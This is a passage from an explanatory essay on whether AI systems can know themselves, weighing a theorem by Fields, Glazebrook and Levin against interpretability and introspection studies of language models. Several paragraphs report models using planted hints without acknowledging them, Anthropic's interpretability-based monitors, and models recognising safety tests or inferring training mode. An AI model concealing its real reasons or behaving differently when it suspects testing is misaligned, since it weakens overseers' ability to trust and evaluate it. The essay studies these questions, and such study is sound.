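Interpretability researchers want to know how a network produces its outputs, which is closer to what Fields, Glazebrook and Levin mean by determining a system's architecture and function. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had moved away from that goal towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved hard to obtain. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better,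 and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such methods, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. One is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

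Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that one can concisely describe individual neurons in language models and predict when they will fire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Describing every neuron would still not describe what the whole network does, just as knowing every instruction in a program does not immediately reveal its behaviour. Theorem 1 does not settle this disagreement, which is about how much structure networks have and how well the tools work.

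### Checking whether two quantum provers are independent

Some outside checks fail for a reason closer to the one Fields and his co-authors have in mind. In *Whether a quantum computation employs nonlocal resources is operationally undecidable*, Fields, Glazebrook and colleagues (2025) consider a verifier who questions two powerful quantum computers, called provers. The provers may share entangled particles but may not communicate during the questioning, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. An earlier theorem, known as MIP* = RE, implies that two such provers could in principle convince a verifier of modest computing power that a program halts, however long it takes. A physical machine that did this would be remarkable, because no ordinary computer can solve the halting problem.

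Fields and colleagues argue that the verifier cannot establish from the provers' data that there really are two independent provers. The natural test is to have each prover make one of two measurements, with results of +1 or −1, and to combine the average products of their results:

$$\left|\langle A_1B_1\rangle + \langle A_1B_2\rangle + \langle A_2B_1\rangle - \langle A_2B_2\rangle\right|$$

Classical correlations give a value of at most 2, while entanglement can raise it to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. If the value is 2 or less, the verifier cannot tell whether the provers share entanglement, because some entangled states also stay within the classical limit. A value above 2 shows entanglement, but the provers could be two separate machines that share an entangled pair or parts of a single entangled machine. The verifier therefore cannot rule out a single quantum computer, which can solve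 only problems that an ordinary computer can also solve, given enough time. Fields and colleagues conclude that any claim to have solved an undecidable problem in this way is circular.

The argument does not affect the mathematical theorem, which assumes that the provers are independent. As in the quantum frame problem, "undecidable" here means that data are missing. In a real experiment, the verifier could place the provers so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. Fields and colleagues would class this separation as an assumption that works for all practical purposes, since the verifier cannot derive it from the provers' answers.

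## What does the result say about AI systems' knowledge of themselves, and does the evidence agree?

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin apply Theorem 1 to an artificial neural network that learns from corrected examples. The network, S1, consists of units joined by weighted connections and receives two kinds of input. Task inputs, such as images to classify, pass through the units while the weights stay fixed. Corrections from a supervisor change the weights but not the units. In the paper's terms, S1 has two reference frames that it cannot use at once, so a separate component, S2, switches between them with a single control bit. After training, engineers turn off S2 and the frame that updates the weights, and S1 then only processes task inputs.

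Each part of this system holds some classical data and so represents something in the paper's weak sense. A unit's activation represents the task input as processed by earlier units, but only later units can use the activation. Each weight represents past corrections, but only its own connection can use it. The control bit is available only to the mechanism that switches frames. Neither S2 nor any part of S1 has access to the number of units, the full set of weights or the function that S1 computes. S2 could be as simple as a switch that a user flips.

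Fields, Glazebrook and Levin conclude that a network cannot represent to itself whether it is in training or processing mode, although an outside observer may be able to tell from its outputs. They also conclude that networks that explain their own behaviour will partly confabulate, giving plausible explanations that miss the real causes, because they lack full access to the computations involved. In their view, a component that generates explanations can help with the explanation problem (finding out why a network did what it did) but cannot solve it.

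The last two conclusions are about full access, so they don't predict how often a network's explanations will be wrong. An experiment could contradict Theorem 1 only if it showed a system working out the size or complete input-output function of one of its parts by observation alone. None of the experiments on language models attempts this. They are more relevant to the paper's broader statements that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" and that models of oneself face the same restrictions as models of anything else.

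### People and self-editing software

The expectation of confabulation comes partly from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one of them, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with shared theories about why people do such things, rather than with the actual causes.

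Language models, networks trained to continue text, can behave very similarly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choices. When researchers planted hints about the answer, models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

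Fields, Glazebrook and Levin also discuss the narrative self, the story people tell when asked to describe themselves. They cite evidence that people construct this story after the fact, largely with the brain systems they use to interpret other people's minds. The story draws on partly confabulated memories and fades during absorbing activities. A musician can play superbly without it, and trying to observe oneself while playing tends to spoil the performance. On this account, the narrative self is a useful summary of a person's behaviour but does not control it. This is consistent with Theorem 1 but doesn't test the theorem, because the way human brains developed could explain the evidence without any limit on physical systems in general.

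Their software example is a program in which one module edits another. The editing module has only the information that passes through its interface with the rest of the program, so it cannot fully determine, before or after an edit, how the other module will behave in its own surroundings. They compare the editing module to an engineer supervising the training of a network, and to the gene networks that adjust a cell's chemistry using coarse signals. The limit is again on full knowledge, and an editing module can still run tests and reject many bad edits.

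### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a self-model is just one component's model of another, a system need not predict itself better than an outsider who has seen the same behaviour. Such an advantage is called privileged access, which means knowing one's own states more reliably or with less effort than an outside observer could.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested how well language models predict their own responses. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of questions about how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, with the correct answers. They also fine-tuned a second model to predict the first. They then asked about the first model's response to a prompt, for example whether it would be an even number or what its second letter would be, and ran the prompt separately to check. Neither model could write out its reasoning before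 answering.

On tasks that were not in the training data, each model predicted itself better than the other model did:

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, without training it to predict the change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is hard to explain if GPT-4o was relying only on memorised facts about its old behaviour.

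They suggest that a model simulates itself by internally computing the answer it would give and then working out a property of that answer, such as its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also fit with Theorem 1, because running a process is different from holding a description of it. People can find out how they would answer a riddle by trying to solve it, without knowing how they solve riddles.

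But the theorem does not predict this advantage, because it limits both self-observation and outside observation without determining which comes closer to those limits. The advantage is also only over an outsider who sees nothing but the model's behaviour. An engineer with a copy of the weights could run the model to see what it does. Even over an outsider who sees only behaviour, the advantage disappeared on one task. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

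Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access in 21 openly available models. They took pairs of sentences that differed in grammaticality and measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. Separately, they asked the model which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. If a model has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The models' answers did not show this pattern. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, about which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

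Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues' finding may partly reflect differences between the models compared, because the experiment did not control for the models' similarity. The concern is reasonable, but the two results are compatible. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and GPT-4o had only 32.6% accuracy in the earlier experiment before such training.

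More recent findings are also mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to act, but that performance on one task does not easily transfer to others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Theorem 1 is compatible with any mix of successes and failures, as long as no success is complete.

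### Noticing a change in one's own activations

A model's statements about itself may imitate human writing about introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) addressed this by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too. To get a pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

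With the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Opus 4.1 often added details, such as that the thought felt intrusive. Lindsey could not verify these details and thinks the model may have confabulated them.

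Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who correctly sense that something is unusual but invent an explanation of what it is.

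This experiment most closely resembles what Fields, Glazebrook and Levin describe. Under their second corollary, a component can detect that another has changed how it works, but cannot determine what the change means to that other component. The resemblance is limited, because naming one injected word requires far less than complete knowledge of a component. The theorem therefore does not explain why the models failed to do it.

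Researchers also disagree about what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when the models could choose "textual manipulation" instead, they failed to distinguish the two cases reliably. The models may therefore have detected that something was odd, rather than that someone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish introspection in a strong sense, but they do not claim to have shown that models lack it.

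However, low success rates may not be permanent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues improved detection by about 75% by adding a trained pattern to the model's activations. They also found that detection depends on many parts of the network working together, so a single simple bias does not explain it.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's reports with the information available in its activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was, so guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made an equally strong change six layers later. For the first-layer change, a simple classifier that read the activations was right 99.1% of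 the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still no better than chance.

These results make both success and failure harder to interpret. A model can succeed by using a trace that is easy to read, without any general ability to inspect itself. It can also fail because it has not learned to report information that is present in its activations. This differs from the failure in Theorem 1, where the system lacks access to the information.

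### What models can report, and what they can learn to report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a language model's activity that the model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time. The model can report them, keep them active on request and reason with them. Most of its processing takes place outside these patterns. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning.

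They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin also see a link to the theory, because they picture a reference frame as a stack of layers in which each layer monitors the ones below and serves as their memory. If self-knowledge is always partial, one would expect a small reportable part within a much larger unreportable whole. But the theorem doesn't predict how large the reportable part is or what it contains.

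Training can enable a model to report more of its own activity. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, studied models whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Geiping trained the models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". One model has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right one time in 256. Several models learned to report their choice of experts with accuracy well above chance. The main model tested also learned to report other internal quantities, such as how uncertain it had been about the next word, but not what share of the total weight the leading expert had received.

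Because training changes the weights, it can also change which expert a model uses. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run that the model was learning from. Where the correct answer had changed during training, the models mostly gave the current one, so they were not just repeating memorised answers. When two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided between them, the models named one of the two but were effectively guessing which one they had used.

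Geiping's results count against a strict reading of the neural network example. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin write that a unit's activation is available to later units "only for further processing", but that processing can include producing an accurate report of the activation. The results fit much better with their concession that systems can learn self-models under supervision from the environment, because Geiping's software measured the internal states and supplied the correct answers.

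### Can a network tell that it is in training?

The claim about training mode is the most specific of the three conclusions, and it depends on the difference between sensing and inferring. A network senses its mode if the mode itself changes its activations and it can report that change. It infers its mode if it uses clues in the input to work out which mode it is in. An office worker who hears a fire alarm at eleven on the first Monday of the month may infer that it is a drill, although the alarm sounds the same as in a real fire.

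In the simplest kind of training, the network computes its output before the training software changes the weights. Until then, the activations are the same whether or not a change will follow, so the network has nothing to sense. This supports the claim without relying on Theorem 1.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin add that sending the control bit to S1 would make no difference, since the bit would always have the same value within a given mode. This does not follow. If a lamp is always red in one room and always green in another, people who have learned the code can tell which room they are in. A network trained with both values of the bit could similarly learn what they mean. It would then have a correct representation of its mode, obtained through the kind of supervision the paper allows.

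Some training methods also change the computation itself. Dropout, for example, randomly sets some activations to zero, and engineers normally use it only during training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave models a sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed their processing. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. Most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time with the strongest dropout and at least 95.9% with the strongest random noise. A network can therefore detect something that often accompanies training. This would reveal whether it was being trained only if its training used dropout and it had learned to associate dropout with training.

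Other settings have no effect on the network's computation, so it can only infer them. One example is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word from the network's scores. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed to identify its own temperature correctly after writing a sentence. But when researchers asked it for a "factual" sentence, it generally reported a low temperature, which suggests it was judging by the type of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

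Models can also find clues about testing in their input. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared among a model's reportable patterns during safety tests, a sign that it had recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models were more likely than an earlier one to say they were being tested. Theorem 1 does not rule out such inferences, because they rely on evidence about the model's surroundings rather than its own reference frames. They can be wrong, since real tasks and tests can be mistaken for each other. A model that correctly infers it is being tested still has not found out whether it is in training, because a test need not change any weights.
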